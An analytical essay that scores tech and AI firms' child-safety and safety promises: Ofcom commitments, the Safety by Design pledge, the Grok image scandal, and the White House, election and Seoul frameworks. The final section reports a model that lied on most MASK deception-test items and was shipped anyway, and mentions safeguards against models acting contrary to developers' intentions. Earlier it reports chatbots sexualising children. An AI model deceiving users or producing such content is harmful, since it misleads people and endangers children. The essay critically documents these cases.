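Snap missed its end-of-summer deadline for turning off Snapchat's "Find Friends" feature by default for children in the UK. Ofcom announced on 6 November that Snapchat had begun the change, according to Reuters (2026), in *Snapchat starts disabling friend-finder feature for UK children, regulator says*. That was at least six weeks after the deadline, and Snap had only started. It now expects effective age checks to be in place by the end of the year. Until they are, children who signed up as adults may not get the protection.

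The delay is more telling because Snap was already testing the change in May, using the information it had about users' ages. In November Oliver Griffiths of Ofcom called the change "long overdue" and said the regulator would monitor it. Ofcom also reminded other firms that failing to deal with grooming could lead to fines of up to 10% of their global revenue. In its reply, which appears in Ammon News' *Snapchat starts disabling friend-finder feature for UK children* (2026), Snapchat said it would continue to strengthen its protections and work constructively with Ofcom, but it did not explain the delay.

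Even so, Snap has begun to change a default it had left in place for years, most likely because of pressure from Ofcom. The change applies only in the UK. If Snap had decided on its own that suggesting strangers to children was a bad idea, it would probably have stopped doing so elsewhere too.

Meta moved faster on the easiest of its three promises. TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands access to content controls for teens* (2026), published on 3 June, reported that Meta had announced the 13+ setting for teenagers on Facebook and Messenger worldwide. The announcement came less than two weeks after Ofcom's report, but Meta had already built the setting for Instagram, so it may have planned the extension before Ofcom asked. The announcement also doesn't show that the filter works, and Instagram's content filters did badly when researchers tested them in 2025.

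### Reading the promises closely

Ofcom described some promises in two ways, which makes them harder to score. In its press release, Ofcom wrote that Meta's new setting would hide teenagers' connection lists by default. In the report published the same day, it wrote that Meta was developing a setting "to manage" those lists. If the setting is optional, few teenagers are likely to use it. Meta's letter is confidential, so outsiders can't check which version Meta agreed to.

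Snap's promise has a similar problem. Ofcom told the public that adult strangers would be unable to contact children on Snapchat by default, but the measure it described in detail only stops the app from suggesting such contacts. By November, Ofcom was writing only that the change would make contact harder. In tests that ended in June, an adult's account could find a child's account on Snapchat and send it messages. Researchers should now repeat that test in the UK, first by looking for the child among the app's suggestions and then by searching for the child's username. If the search still works, Snap could be keeping the narrower promise even though Ofcom's broader statement is false.

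As of May, Meta had also declined to promise that Instagram and Facebook would stop suggesting children's accounts to other users and stop suggesting new contacts to children. Ofcom considers this change particularly important, but the law allows firms to meet their duties in other ways, so declining does not in itself break the law.

In May, the companies' answers showed only that regulatory pressure can produce promises, although 5Rights called them "definitive proof" that sustained pressure can make companies protect children (*Ofcom intervention pushes Snap, Meta and Roblox to commit to child safety*). Snap's change in November is better evidence that pressure can lead to protection, but it concerns one feature at one firm.

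### TikTok and YouTube

TikTok and YouTube made no significant new promises about their feeds. Ofcom had already used its legal powers to require them and Meta to explain how their systems keep harmful content away from children, and TikTok and YouTube pointed to their responses. In May Ofcom was also considering whether to order audits by outside experts or remotely watch the firms' systems at work.

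On 16 July, Ofcom opened a formal investigation into TikTok. It was concerned about harmful content and about TikTok's method of inferring users' ages, which may have failed to identify a significant proportion of children (*Investigation into TikTok’s compliance with duties to protect children*, 2026). Opening an investigation doesn't mean that Ofcom thinks TikTok broke the law.

Ofcom opened its investigation of Meta's Instagram Instants in October, five months after Meta made its promises, so the record gives only weak support to the idea that firms make promises to avoid investigations. But a firm that makes no new promises, such as TikTok, gives the regulator less to monitor and more reason to use its formal powers.

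Those powers still depend on accurate information from the firm. In July 2024 Ofcom fined TikTok £1.875 million for submitting inaccurate data about its parental controls and being slow to report the error, according to TNW's *Ofcom opens a child safety investigation into TikTok*. Ofcom blamed poor data management. A regulator that could monitor the systems directly would rely less on a firm's own figures.

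Some of these promises may soon matter less. The UK's ban on social media for under-16s is expected to take effect in spring 2027 and would cover Snapchat, Instagram, Facebook, TikTok and YouTube. If the ban works, Snap's new default will mainly benefit 16- and 17-year-olds.

### Roblox

Roblox, a platform where users play games made by other users, differs from the other five services because it wants young children as customers. Its minimum age is five. It has to address the risk of grooming by controlling whom children meet, because it can't promise to keep them out.

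Roblox had made several changes before it answered Ofcom. It turned off voice chat for under-13s and began estimating users' ages from images of their faces. Users can now chat only with "trusted friends" and people in similar age groups. In April it announced two new account types. In Roblox Kids, for ages 5 to 8, all communication is off by default. In Roblox Select, for ages 9 to 15, chat becomes available gradually, with different default settings for under-13s and those aged 13 to 15.

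These commitments are promising by the standards of the earlier cases because they are specific, most are on by default, and an outsider could check many of them with test accounts. Turning off communication for the youngest children also removes a risky function entirely, and removing risky functions was one of the approaches that worked best in the 2026 tests of social media. The later promise of a switch for parents is weaker because few parents use such controls.

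Age-based chat depends on the age check, as Ofcom also warned. Suppose a game has one million adults and 500,000 children aged 13 to 15, and the check wrongly places 1% of the adults in the children's group. That group would contain 10,000 adults, or about one person in 51, and a child who chatted with 50 people in it would probably meet at least one adult. Most of those adults would be harmless, but an adult who wants to reach children will try harder than others to pass as a child, for instance by using an account that a child has already verified.

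The exception for trusted friends also needs testing. It lets siblings of different ages talk while they play, but grooming works by winning trust. Testers should find out whether an adult who talks to a child outside Roblox could persuade the child to add them as a trusted friend, and whether Roblox would warn the child or tell a parent.

An Ofcom survey could help show whether children's experiences improve, but it first included Roblox in the November and December 2025 round, so there are no comparable earlier figures. In that round, 25% of children aged 8 to 17 recalled seeing harmful content on Roblox, the same share as on WhatsApp. The survey is also a poor measure of grooming because its questions are about content, and a friendly message from a stranger may not seem harmful to a child at the time.

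Lawsuits don't settle the matter either. Louisiana sued Roblox in August 2025, accusing it of failing to protect children from predators, and other states followed. Roblox disputes the accusations. The Louisiana case began before Roblox restricted chat by age, so a verdict against the company would reveal little about whether those restrictions work.

Roblox was more open with the public than most of the other firms, because it let Ofcom publish a version of its response. Ofcom's headline counted Roblox among the firms that had committed to reporting their risk assessments after significant changes, but Ofcom wrote in its detailed summary that Roblox "will endeavour" to do so. That is a weaker promise, because Roblox could fail to report an assessment and still claim that it had tried.

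### When the law requires the protection

If promises are so uneven, lawmakers could require the protections instead. Australia has gone furthest. Since December 2025 it has required large social media platforms to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from having accounts.

The law had an immediate effect. According to Digital Watch's *Australia reviews compliance with under-16 social media age ban*, platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by the middle of that month and had blocked more than 300,000 others by March 2026. No voluntary promise about minimum ages has had a similar effect. In the UK, online safety law does not explicitly require firms to enforce their own minimum ages, and most children aged 8 to 12 still use at least one of the largest platforms.

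But the law is meant to change children's behavior, which account removals don't measure directly. Many Australian under-16s kept their accounts, opened new ones or passed the age checks. The number of accounts removed also doesn't measure how many children were affected, because one child may have several accounts and some may have been inactive. By March the regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, was investigating five major platforms.

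One of its complaints was that some platforms let users retry age checks. If a 14-year-old has a 10% chance of passing as 16 on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of passing at least once in $n$ attempts is $1-0.9^n$, which is 41% for five attempts and 65% for ten. Attempts with the same face are not fully independent, but a child can change the lighting, the camera angle or the person in front of the camera. A platform could therefore install a fairly accurate check, as the law seems to require, and undo much of its benefit by allowing retries.

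The regulator also found that some platforms encouraged users to update their ages, and that parents often had trouble finding how to report an underage account. The law left firms to decide what counted as reasonable steps, and some chose steps that were easy to evade.

California's laws on reporting abuse had a similar weakness. Since January 2025, one law has required platforms to give users a "reasonably accessible" way to report CSAM, and another a "prominent" way to report cyberbullying. Lawmakers had given the platforms the extra year they requested to prepare for the CSAM law. *Child Cruelty by Design* (2025), from the University of San Diego's Children's Advocacy Institute, then tested the reporting tools in four mobile apps.

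| App | Taps needed to report CSAM | Separate form for legally protected reports |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 5 | Yes, through small print at the bottom of a menu |
| Facebook | 5 | Yes, at the bottom of a menu |
| Snapchat | 4 or 5 | No |
| TikTok | 5, or 6 for the separate form | Yes, but missing from the most obvious menu |

The institute concluded that all four had failed. But the law does not specify a number of taps, so the institute wrote its own standard, which required a clearly labelled tool visible within one or two taps. On Instagram and Facebook, a link to the form appears after two taps, although the link refers to "nudes", which doesn't describe much of the abuse that children need to report. If the test is only whether a separate form exists somewhere in the app, three of the four pass and Snapchat fails.

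The institute, which campaigns for stronger laws, accused the firms of making reporting difficult on purpose. Its screenshots support a complaint about design, though they can't establish intent. Snapchat gives a child 250 characters, about 45 words, to describe what happened. Reporting cyberbullying on Instagram takes seven taps, and Instagram doesn't mention the child's rights under California law before the child sends the report.

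"Reasonably accessible" is vague in the same way many promises are, because two careful readers can look at the same screen and disagree about whether the firm has complied. No law required the shops' policy on M-rated games, but each visit had a clear result because the teenager either bought the game or didn't.

California's cyberbullying law does have one requirement that is as easy to check. Platforms have 36 hours to confirm that they have received a report. The institute did not test this because it would have had to file false reports. Families and schools with real cases could test it by noting when they sent each report and when the confirmation arrived. If they did this every year and published the results for each platform by name, California would have something close to the commission's surveys of game shops.

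## Checking AI firms' promises to protect children

In April 2024 ten AI firms signed Safety by Design, a pledge to guard against AI-generated CSAM and other sexual harm to children. Thorn organised it with All Tech Is Human, a nonprofit that works on technology's effects on society.

The signatories run different kinds of businesses. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI build or sell general-purpose models, and Stability AI makes image generators. Metaphysic produces effects for film studios. Civitai runs a website where users share image models. Invoke, which sells image-making software, joined in July 2024.

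The pledge covers only sexual exploitation, so a chatbot's maker does not break it if the chatbot gives a 14-year-old dangerous advice about dieting.

### What the firms signed

The pledge has three principles, one for each stage in the life of an AI model, and each has three parts.

| Stage | What the signatories promised |
|---|---|
| Develop | Keep CSAM out of training data; test whether models can produce it; mark AI-made images in ways that resist tampering |
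| Deploy | Detect and block abusive requests and results; assess models before hosting them; publish child-safety information about models |
| Maintain | Remove abusive models and "nudify" services, which turn ordinary photos into fake nudes; invest in research; fight CSAM on their own platforms |

Under the codes used earlier for Instagram's Teen Accounts, none of the nine parts has a date, an outside checker or a penalty. Some of the wording is also soft, such as the promises to "endeavor" to publish information about their models and to mark images "as technically feasible". One of the clearest parts is the promise to report any confirmed CSAM in training data, but US law already requires firms to report CSAM they become aware of.

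Thorn's *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024), the paper behind the pledge, recommends more detailed measures. Some firms accepted only the principles and others also accepted these measures, so two signatories may have promised different things.

The promise to publish progress is the easiest to check. Portnoff's *Safety by Design Three-Month Progress Report* says that Thorn and All Tech Is Human recommended a report every three months. Civitai, Invoke and Metaphysic agreed, while the other eight firms chose to report once a year.

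### The first annual report

The first report on all eleven firms, Portnoff and Simpson's *Safety by Design* (2025), came out in October and covers the year to April 2025. Firms could answer a survey from Thorn, point to documents they had already published, or do both.

| How the firm reported | Firms |
|---|---|
| Survey only | Civitai, Invoke, Meta, Metaphysic, Mistral AI, OpenAI |
| Own documents only | Amazon, Microsoft, Stability AI |
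| Both | Anthropic, Google |

Every signatory therefore kept the promise to report in some form, which means that keeping it tells us nothing about how the firms differ.

Firms that answered the survey could also let Thorn compare their answers with their commitments and publish what was missing. Only four agreed, and Thorn listed a total of 26 missing measures across the four firms.

| Firm | Missing | Examples |
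|---|---|---|
| Mistral AI | 9 | Checking what its hosted models produce; safeguards for customers who retrain its models |
| Civitai | 8 | Assessing models before hosting them; checking its site against verified lists of known CSAM |
| Invoke | 6 | Checking users' uploads for known CSAM |
| Metaphysic | 3 | Regular testing of its models for the ability to produce CSAM |

The other seven firms have no list because they didn't agree to one, and some of their answers contain gaps that Thorn would probably have listed. The four firms with lists are therefore not necessarily the worst. Anthropic, for example, had promised to detect and remove CSAM from its training data. A year later it was still setting up hash-matching, which compares files with digital fingerprints of known abuse images. The risk was lower at Anthropic because its models could not produce images during that year.

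OpenAI answered the question about training data in one sentence, saying that it takes steps to remove CSAM and other harmful content and uses less personal data. When asked about supporting developers, it said it works closely with its product team but did not mention the child-safety information that the pledge calls for.

The most common protection was checking what users ask for. Seven of the eight firms that answered the survey reported doing this, and the eighth, Metaphysic, has no outside users. Tamper-resistant marking was the weakest area. All four firms with a published list had yet to show that their marks would survive attempts to remove them. Across models that anyone can download, use of such marks was "nearly zero", according to Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025), a summary published with the report.

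### Why outsiders have tested so little

Thorn did not check any of the firms' answers, and its report has a prominent disclaimer saying so. Thorn is also not fully independent of the signatories. It sells detection software and advice to technology companies, and OpenAI uses its software. Thorn still published long lists of gaps, but only for firms that had agreed to it.

Researchers mostly can't use test accounts to check these promises. Meta told Thorn that US law forbids creating CSAM even to test a safety system. Google said that it had written more than 19,000 test prompts and evaluated over 700,000 responses in 2024, within the limits of the law, but it did not give the share of responses that failed. Without that figure, outsiders can't tell whether the models did well or whether next year's models do better.

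Outsiders can still check several of the promises lawfully. They can look for child-safety information in a model's documentation, or test whether the mark on a harmless AI-made image survives a screenshot. They can also ask a service to undress a consenting adult tester in a photo. If the service refuses, it would probably refuse for a child's photo too. If it complies, the result is harder to interpret, because the service may block such requests separately when the photo shows a child.

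Thorn wants governments and firms to work together to arrange lawful tests that come closer to the real risk. It has since written a safety protocol with the UK AI Security Institute, and argues that such technical standards make outside audits possible.

### What the published numbers measure

Thorn's summary lists "real wins", including hundreds of thousands of blocked attempts to make harmful content, hundreds of abusive models removed and millions of warnings shown to users. In the firm-by-firm report, only Civitai gives figures large enough to account for any of these, so the table below shows its figures. The first two columns come from the quarterly results that Thorn (2025) published, and the last comes from the annual report.

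| Civitai's figures | October 2024 | January 2025 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive prompts detected | Over 120,000 | Over 252,000 | 338,292 |
| Attempts to upload abusive models blocked | Over 400 | – | 380 |
| Abusive models removed after upload | 5–10 a month | 183 | 258 |
| Accounts banned | – | 17,436 | 21,842 |

The April column gives totals since Civitai joined the pledge, so its number of blocked uploads should be at least as large as the October figure, but it is smaller. Perhaps Civitai changed its definition, corrected a mistake or included earlier months in the October figure, but neither document explains the difference.

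The number of warnings is odder, because Civitai reported showing 1,691,460, exactly five times its 338,292 abusive prompts. Civitai says the number is higher because it warns users before it has established what they intend. That would explain a higher number, but an exact multiple would be a remarkable coincidence. Civitai more likely assumed five warnings per abusive prompt and multiplied. An estimate is fine if the firm labels it as one, but Civitai presented this figure as a count.

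Even accurate counts would show only what a firm caught. Invoke detected 73 abusive prompts in its first three months in the pledge, about 2,750 in the next three and 480 in the three after that. Abuse itself probably didn't change that much, because Invoke replaced an outside monitoring tool with its own during the middle period, and the new tool errs on the side of flagging too much. Invoke also said that it had not yet found a case that its system missed, but this is weak reassurance because a firm rarely learns about such cases.

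Percentages can mislead too. Mistral reported that it had audited 100% of its datasets for CSAM, but according to a footnote in the report, the figure refers to Mistral's general filter for adult content. Such a filter can miss exploitative images of children that contain no nudity. Civitai put the accuracy of its image detection at 75% to 80%, but accuracy doesn't show what share of abusive images a detector catches, which is the figure that matters. If one image in 1,000 is abusive, a detector that never flags anything is 99.9% accurate.

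Meta's answer on training data relies partly on other firms' promises. Meta filters its datasets for CSAM unless people have fully reviewed them or it has evidence that the platform they came from already screens for it. One of its criteria is whether the platform publicly says that it monitors for CSAM and removes it. Public statements about child safety have often turned out to be incomplete, so Meta would do better to filter datasets from these platforms too.

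### Civitai and the models it hosts

Civitai joined the pledge under pressure, which fits the pattern of adverse selection. Its cloud provider, OctoML, dropped it in December 2023, days after the news site 404 Media reported that people were using Civitai to make images that might count as CSAM, according to Engadget's *Controversial AI image platform Civitai dropped by its cloud computing provider*.

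The pledge's most important promise for Civitai is to host other people's models responsibly. In July 2024 Thorn found that Civitai was not assessing new models for the ability to produce CSAM before hosting them, and had not assessed the models already on its site. In October Civitai reported no progress, citing other priorities. Both gaps remained in January 2025 and still appeared in the annual report.

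Civitai relied heavily on users to report bad models, and it acknowledged that this could delay detection. It also still hosted versions of an older model that researchers had shown could generate CSAM. Civitai replied that no automated technology existed for assessing models on this scale and that it lacked the hardware to run its own. It expected to launch a trial system later in 2025. It had added safeguards to the models it ran on its own servers and was testing safeguards for the rest.

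Civitai did make progress elsewhere. By January 2025 it had begun scanning the images that users generated on its servers and had banned nudify tools. It also deserves some credit for letting Thorn publish the same embarrassing gaps four times. Parents and regulators could learn from those reports exactly which promise Civitai had yet to keep, but they couldn't learn that about Amazon or Microsoft from the annual report.

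*A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) shows how well Civitai enforced a different rule, its ban on sexually explicit deepfakes of real people. The study covers 4,847 requests in which users offered payment for particular images or models, made between October 2023 and January 2025, a period that includes months before and after the pledge. The researchers confirmed that 323 of the requests asked for depictions of real people, and at least 24 of those came with example images that Civitai's own system had rated as adult content.

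Civitai's written ban had not kept forbidden requests off the site. Most of the explicit requests were about famous women, however, so they aren't evidence of a breach of the child-safety pledge.

Civitai changed its policy in May 2025 and banned all models designed to imitate real people. It cited new laws as part of the reason, and 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* also describes growing pressure from payment companies. 404 Media reported that Civitai was about to lose credit card payments altogether.

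Tensor.Art, a rival site that had not signed the pledge, also restricted models of celebrities and pornographic content and blamed payment companies, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*. Since a signatory and a non-signatory made similar changes under the same pressure, the pledge isn't needed to explain either change. Two firms are a tiny sample, but the threat of losing card payments seems to have led within weeks to changes that a year of progress reports had not brought about.

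In response to the ban, users uploaded more than 5,000 of the models it covered to Hugging Face, a much larger site for sharing AI models and another non-signatory, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Civitai could truthfully report removing thousands of models even if most of them were still easy to find elsewhere.

### Meta, Character.AI and OpenAI

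The pledge does not cover most promises about how chatbots treat children, but it partly covers one case at Meta, because it also applies to written material that sexualises children. In its survey answers, Meta said it had trained its models to recognise prompts that sexualise children and to block the responses.

In August 2025, two months before Thorn published those answers, Reuters reported that an internal Meta document allowed the company's chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, said the passages allowing such conversations were mistakes that contradicted its policies, and removed them. Meta did not mention the episode in its answers in the progress report.

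If testers had graded the chatbot against those rules, a sensual conversation with a child could have passed, so outsiders need to see the rules as well as the test results.

Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters, did not sign the pledge. It introduced a more restricted model for under-18s in December 2024. In September 2025 two campaign groups, ParentsTogether Action and the Heat Initiative, published a test in which adults used accounts registered to children. The test recorded 669 harmful exchanges in 50 hours, or about one every four and a half minutes. Character.AI replied that the groups had not consulted it and that it had invested heavily in safety. The test did not compare Character.AI with other chatbots, and the groups decided what counted as harmful, but a rate this high is hard to attribute to a few unusual conversations.

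In October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by late November. This promise was far better than its earlier ones because it had a date, it removed the risky function entirely, and anyone with a test account could check it. The remaining weakness was age assurance, since a teenager the company mistook for an adult could keep chatting.

Character.AI announced its bankruptcy in October 2026. A bankrupt company's service may be sold, and the new owner can drop the company's voluntary promises unless the terms of sale, a law or a court order requires it to keep them. Researchers should record who owns a service each time they check a promise, and check again after a sale.

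OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025. They are opt-in and require a parent and a teenager to link their accounts. A Washington Post columnist got around them in about five minutes by logging out and creating a new account. OpenAI had warned at the launch that people could bypass its safeguards if they tried. It later added age prediction, which estimates whether a user is under 18 and applies the teenage settings without a parent having to act.

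Age prediction could reach far more teenagers than the opt-in controls, but its value depends on how often it gets ages wrong. It may be most likely to miss teenagers who write like adults or pretend to be adults. For outsiders to judge the system, OpenAI would need to publish the share of teenagers it misses at each age and the share of adults it wrongly restricts.

In October 2026 eight US states sued OpenAI, accusing it of falsely presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children. OpenAI answered that it had built strong protections for different ages. The allegations are untested and mostly concern matters outside the pledge, so OpenAI could keep every part of the pledge and still lose these cases.

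OpenAI has better evidence for one promise that the pledge does cover, to invest in research and technology against abuse. In November 2026 it published a model card, or technical description, for software that recognises CSAM in images (OpenAI, 2026). The card includes test results, performance across demographic groups, trials by partners and known limitations. Other organisations can compare these results with their own, which they could not do if OpenAI had only stated that it invests in safety. Mistral declined to tell Thorn how well its detection software performed.

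### Grok, from a firm that did not sign

Grok is the chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which has since become SpaceXAI. The company is not among the eleven firms that Thorn lists as signatories, so what happened in early 2026 does not count as a broken Safety by Design promise.

Grok gained a feature that let users of the social network X edit pictures with one click. According to the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026), Grok then produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 of children. In January 2026 X said that it had blocked Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing.

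The centre is a campaign group with a long-running dispute with X, and its totals are estimates from a sample. "Sexualised" covers more than CSAM. But even if the estimate for children were ten times too high, Grok would still have made over 2,000 sexualised images of children in less than two weeks.

The estimate of 23,000 isn't comparable with the 191 AI-made abuse images that Civitai reported detecting among its users' creations in a year, so the gap between them doesn't show that the pledge works. Civitai counted what its own systems caught and its staff confirmed as CSAM, while the centre estimated everything in a wider category, including images that had gone undetected. Grok's images were also easier to study because they appeared publicly on X. Researchers can't draw a similar sample from images that people make in private with other firms' tools.

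Lawsuits don't separate signatories from other firms either. In July 2026, more plaintiffs joined a proposed class action against SpaceXAI and against Stability AI, which did sign the pledge. They allege that people used the companies' tools to make sexually explicit images of them as children (Huo, 2026, *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material*). Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says* reports a separate suit that accuses xAI of training Grok on abusive images that Grok itself had produced. No court has yet decided whether these allegations are true. For Stability AI, a researcher would also need to know when it released the tool in question, because a firm can't recall an image model that people downloaded before the firm signed the pledge.

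### Did signatories do better?

The Grok scandal makes the signatories look good, while Civitai's record makes them look bad. Neither case can establish whether firms' promises predict what happens, because each concerns a single firm that attracted attention for its failures.

Sites that host models offer a slightly fairer comparison. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) found that the number of deepfake models jumped on both Civitai and Hugging Face in August 2024, four months after Civitai signed. The likely cause was the release that month of Flux, a powerful new image model. Any effect the pledge had on Civitai was too small to prevent the jump.

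In July 2026 AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) examined requests to image tools on Hugging Face. It found that 73% were sexual, that 83% of those sought to undress or otherwise sexualise someone, and that 6.7% targeted a minor. Attempts to sexualise a child therefore made up about 7% of all requests, or about 4% if the 6.7% is a share only of requests that sought to sexualise someone. These figures are alarming, but AI Forensics chose popular tools and added some of its own, and it did not run the same study on Civitai. The figures also don't show how many requests succeeded.

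A proper comparison would send the same lawful requests to similar services from both groups in the same week, using accounts with the same stated age. Even then, there are few firms to compare. Suppose a study covers eight image generators, five from signatories and three from other firms. If all five signatories pass and the other three fail, the probability of that split occurring by chance is 1 in 56, or about 2%. If one signatory also fails, the probability rises to 5 in 70, or 7%, which many researchers would consider inconclusive. A study this small could therefore show a difference only if its result were almost perfect.

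It still wouldn't show that signing caused the difference. Google and Microsoft had large safety teams and valuable reputations before the pledge. The researchers would need results from before April 2024, and the law made those hard to collect.

A company can also make similar commitments without signing the pledge. Runway, which makes video generators, isn't on Thorn's list of signatories, but its *Our Approach to Child Safety* says that its practices closely match the pledge and describes screening training data for sexual content involving minors. A study that compared only signatories with non-signatories would count Runway as having promised nothing.

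Figures on harm can't yet show whether the promises are working. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a UK charity that finds CSAM online and gets it removed, identified 8,029 realistic AI-made images and videos of abuse in 2025, according to its report *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026). It then found more AI-made images in the first half of 2026 than in the whole of 2025 (IWF, 2026). This suggests that the problem is growing or that the charity is getting better at finding it. The signatories may have slowed the growth, but these totals can't show that because they aren't broken down by which firm's tools made the images.

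Some of that information exists. Civitai says that when it reports an AI-made image to the US clearinghouse, it names the model that produced the image, if it knows. Thorn wants all firms and hotlines to pass on such details. If the clearinghouse published yearly counts by tool, outsiders could begin to compare signatories with other firms. The counts should leave out images that a firm found on its own service, because including them would make firms look worse for searching more thoroughly.

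## How far the child-safety record applies to AI labs' other safety claims

AI labs also make safety promises that have little to do with children. They promise to test whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack, to protect the model from theft, and in some cases to halt work if it becomes too dangerous. Researchers and campaign groups have scored several sets of these promises and run into many problems familiar from social media.

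### The White House commitments

Fifteen firms made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023, and Apple made the same ones in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a firm offers rewards to outsiders who find flaws. They used only documents the firms had published by the end of 2024.

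The average score was 52%. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each scored 83%, while Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored 13%.

These scores measure public disclosure, not safety. A firm got a "yes" if the researchers found a document showing that it had done something, and a "no" means that it either had done nothing or had not told the public. Only one of the eight commitments required firms to publish anything, so a firm could keep the other seven in full and still score badly.

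The lowest average, 17%, was for securing model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the lab's safeguards. Eleven of the 16 firms scored zero, but firms have good reason not to publish security details that could help thieves, and some signatories barely develop models of their own. The 17% therefore doesn't measure how well the firms protect their weights. Outsiders mostly have no evidence either way, so they should treat a firm's claim to have good security as unconfirmed rather than false. Firms could probably say more without helping thieves, since for each of the three available points, at least one firm had published enough to earn it.

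High scores should be read with the same care. Meta earned the point for "protecting children" through its partnerships with Thorn and the US clearinghouse for reports of child sexual abuse. Wang and colleagues gave credit for such steps even when a firm's other conduct conflicted with them, and they noted that encryption on Meta's platform prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They also gave points for marking AI-made audio and images to many firms that made no models producing either. If all nine firms without such models received all four of these points, leaving the points out would lower the overall average to about 48%.

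Vague wording also made the scoring harder. The two coders agreed on 76% of their initial scores. If each scored "yes" about half the time, kappa would be only about 0.5.

All 16 firms made essentially the same promises, so the promises don't distinguish a firm that scored 83% from one that scored 13%. Membership of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, was more informative, because its six members had the six highest scores. Those members are also mostly the largest developers, which have more staff to write reports and more models to report on. Nobody scored comparable firms that had not signed, so the study gives no likelihood ratio for signing.

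### The election accord

In February 2024, 27 firms, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok, signed an accord on deceptive AI content in elections. One of its eight commitments was to be open with the public. The Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) reviewed what the firms reported over the following year.

Senator Mark Warner, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to the firms in May 2024, and 85% gave him some information. Fewer than half posted an update on the accord's website. In December the Brennan Center, a policy institute, asked all 27 firms for more information, and 12 replied. Firms may have been more willing to answer a powerful senator than a policy institute, though some may have felt by December that they had already reported enough.

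On average, the reports covered 66.4% of the eight commitments. Like the White House score, this figure measures what firms said. The Brennan Center did not check their accounts, and the accord gave no outsider the right to audit. The Brennan Center did handle irrelevant commitments better than Wang and colleagues. When a commitment made no sense for a firm, such as content rules for the chip designer ARM, the reviewers marked it "not applicable" instead of giving credit.

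The answers varied widely in quality. Google described specific projects, including a €25 million contribution to a fact-checking fund. X wrote that its safety teams "remain alert" to manipulation, a claim nobody could prove false.

The Brennan Center found no direct evidence that AI-made disinformation had changed the result of a major election. This finding doesn't show that the accord worked, because the Center might have found the same thing without it. This problem is even worse for promises to prevent rare disasters.

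### The Seoul deadline

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 firms made the promises set out in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Four more joined later, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. According to a summary by the law firm Freshfields, each firm promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025, setting the thresholds above which it considered risks intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not keep below those thresholds.

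The first of these promises was unusually easy to check because it had a deadline and a visible result. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, put the deadline at 10 February 2025 and found that ten of the original 16 firms had not publicly fulfilled every part of the commitment. It gave six firms an F and Anthropic the highest grade, a B-.

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* shows that 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework by late 2025. IBM and Samsung had published something narrower, and the other six had published nothing of the kind. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), more than half of the frameworks then in existence dated from 2025, so the deadline may have hurried some firms. New laws were also on the way and may have had the same effect.

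The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) allows a rough comparison with firms that did not sign. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks, examined nine leading developers.

| | Published a framework | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Signed in Seoul | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI | Mistral, Z.ai |
| Did not sign | – | DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud |

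All five firms with a framework had signed, and so had two of the four without one, which gives a likelihood ratio of 2. Knowing that a firm signed would raise the probability that it has a framework from 56% to 71%.

This evidence is encouraging but weak. If signing made no difference, there would still be a one-in-six chance that both non-signatories would lack a framework. Both are also Chinese firms, which work under different rules and expectations. Anthropic published its framework in September 2023, eight months before Seoul, so signing can't have caused it.

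In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 published frameworks on 65 criteria and gave them low marks. They found the commitments so vague that it was hard to predict a firm's decisions or tell whether the firm had kept its word.

### When a framework gets in the way

A safety framework matters most when it would delay a product, and several firms have now reached that point. Gallagher describes four cases for the Midas Project in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*.

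xAI published a draft full of placeholders in February 2025 and a fuller framework in August, six months late. The new version had an admirably clear rule: xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%. xAI argued that the rule did not apply to a model designed for coding.

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to receive a "High" rating for cybersecurity. Critics said that OpenAI's safety policy required models with this rating to have safeguards against acting contrary to their developers' intentions. OpenAI replied that the policy's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure.

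Google had promised new evaluations whenever an update brought a "material increase in performance". In the same month it updated Deep Think, a version of Gemini 3. The updated version scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. A spokesperson first told the Midas Project that the earlier evaluations applied, then said that Google had done additional ones and found the model safe to launch.

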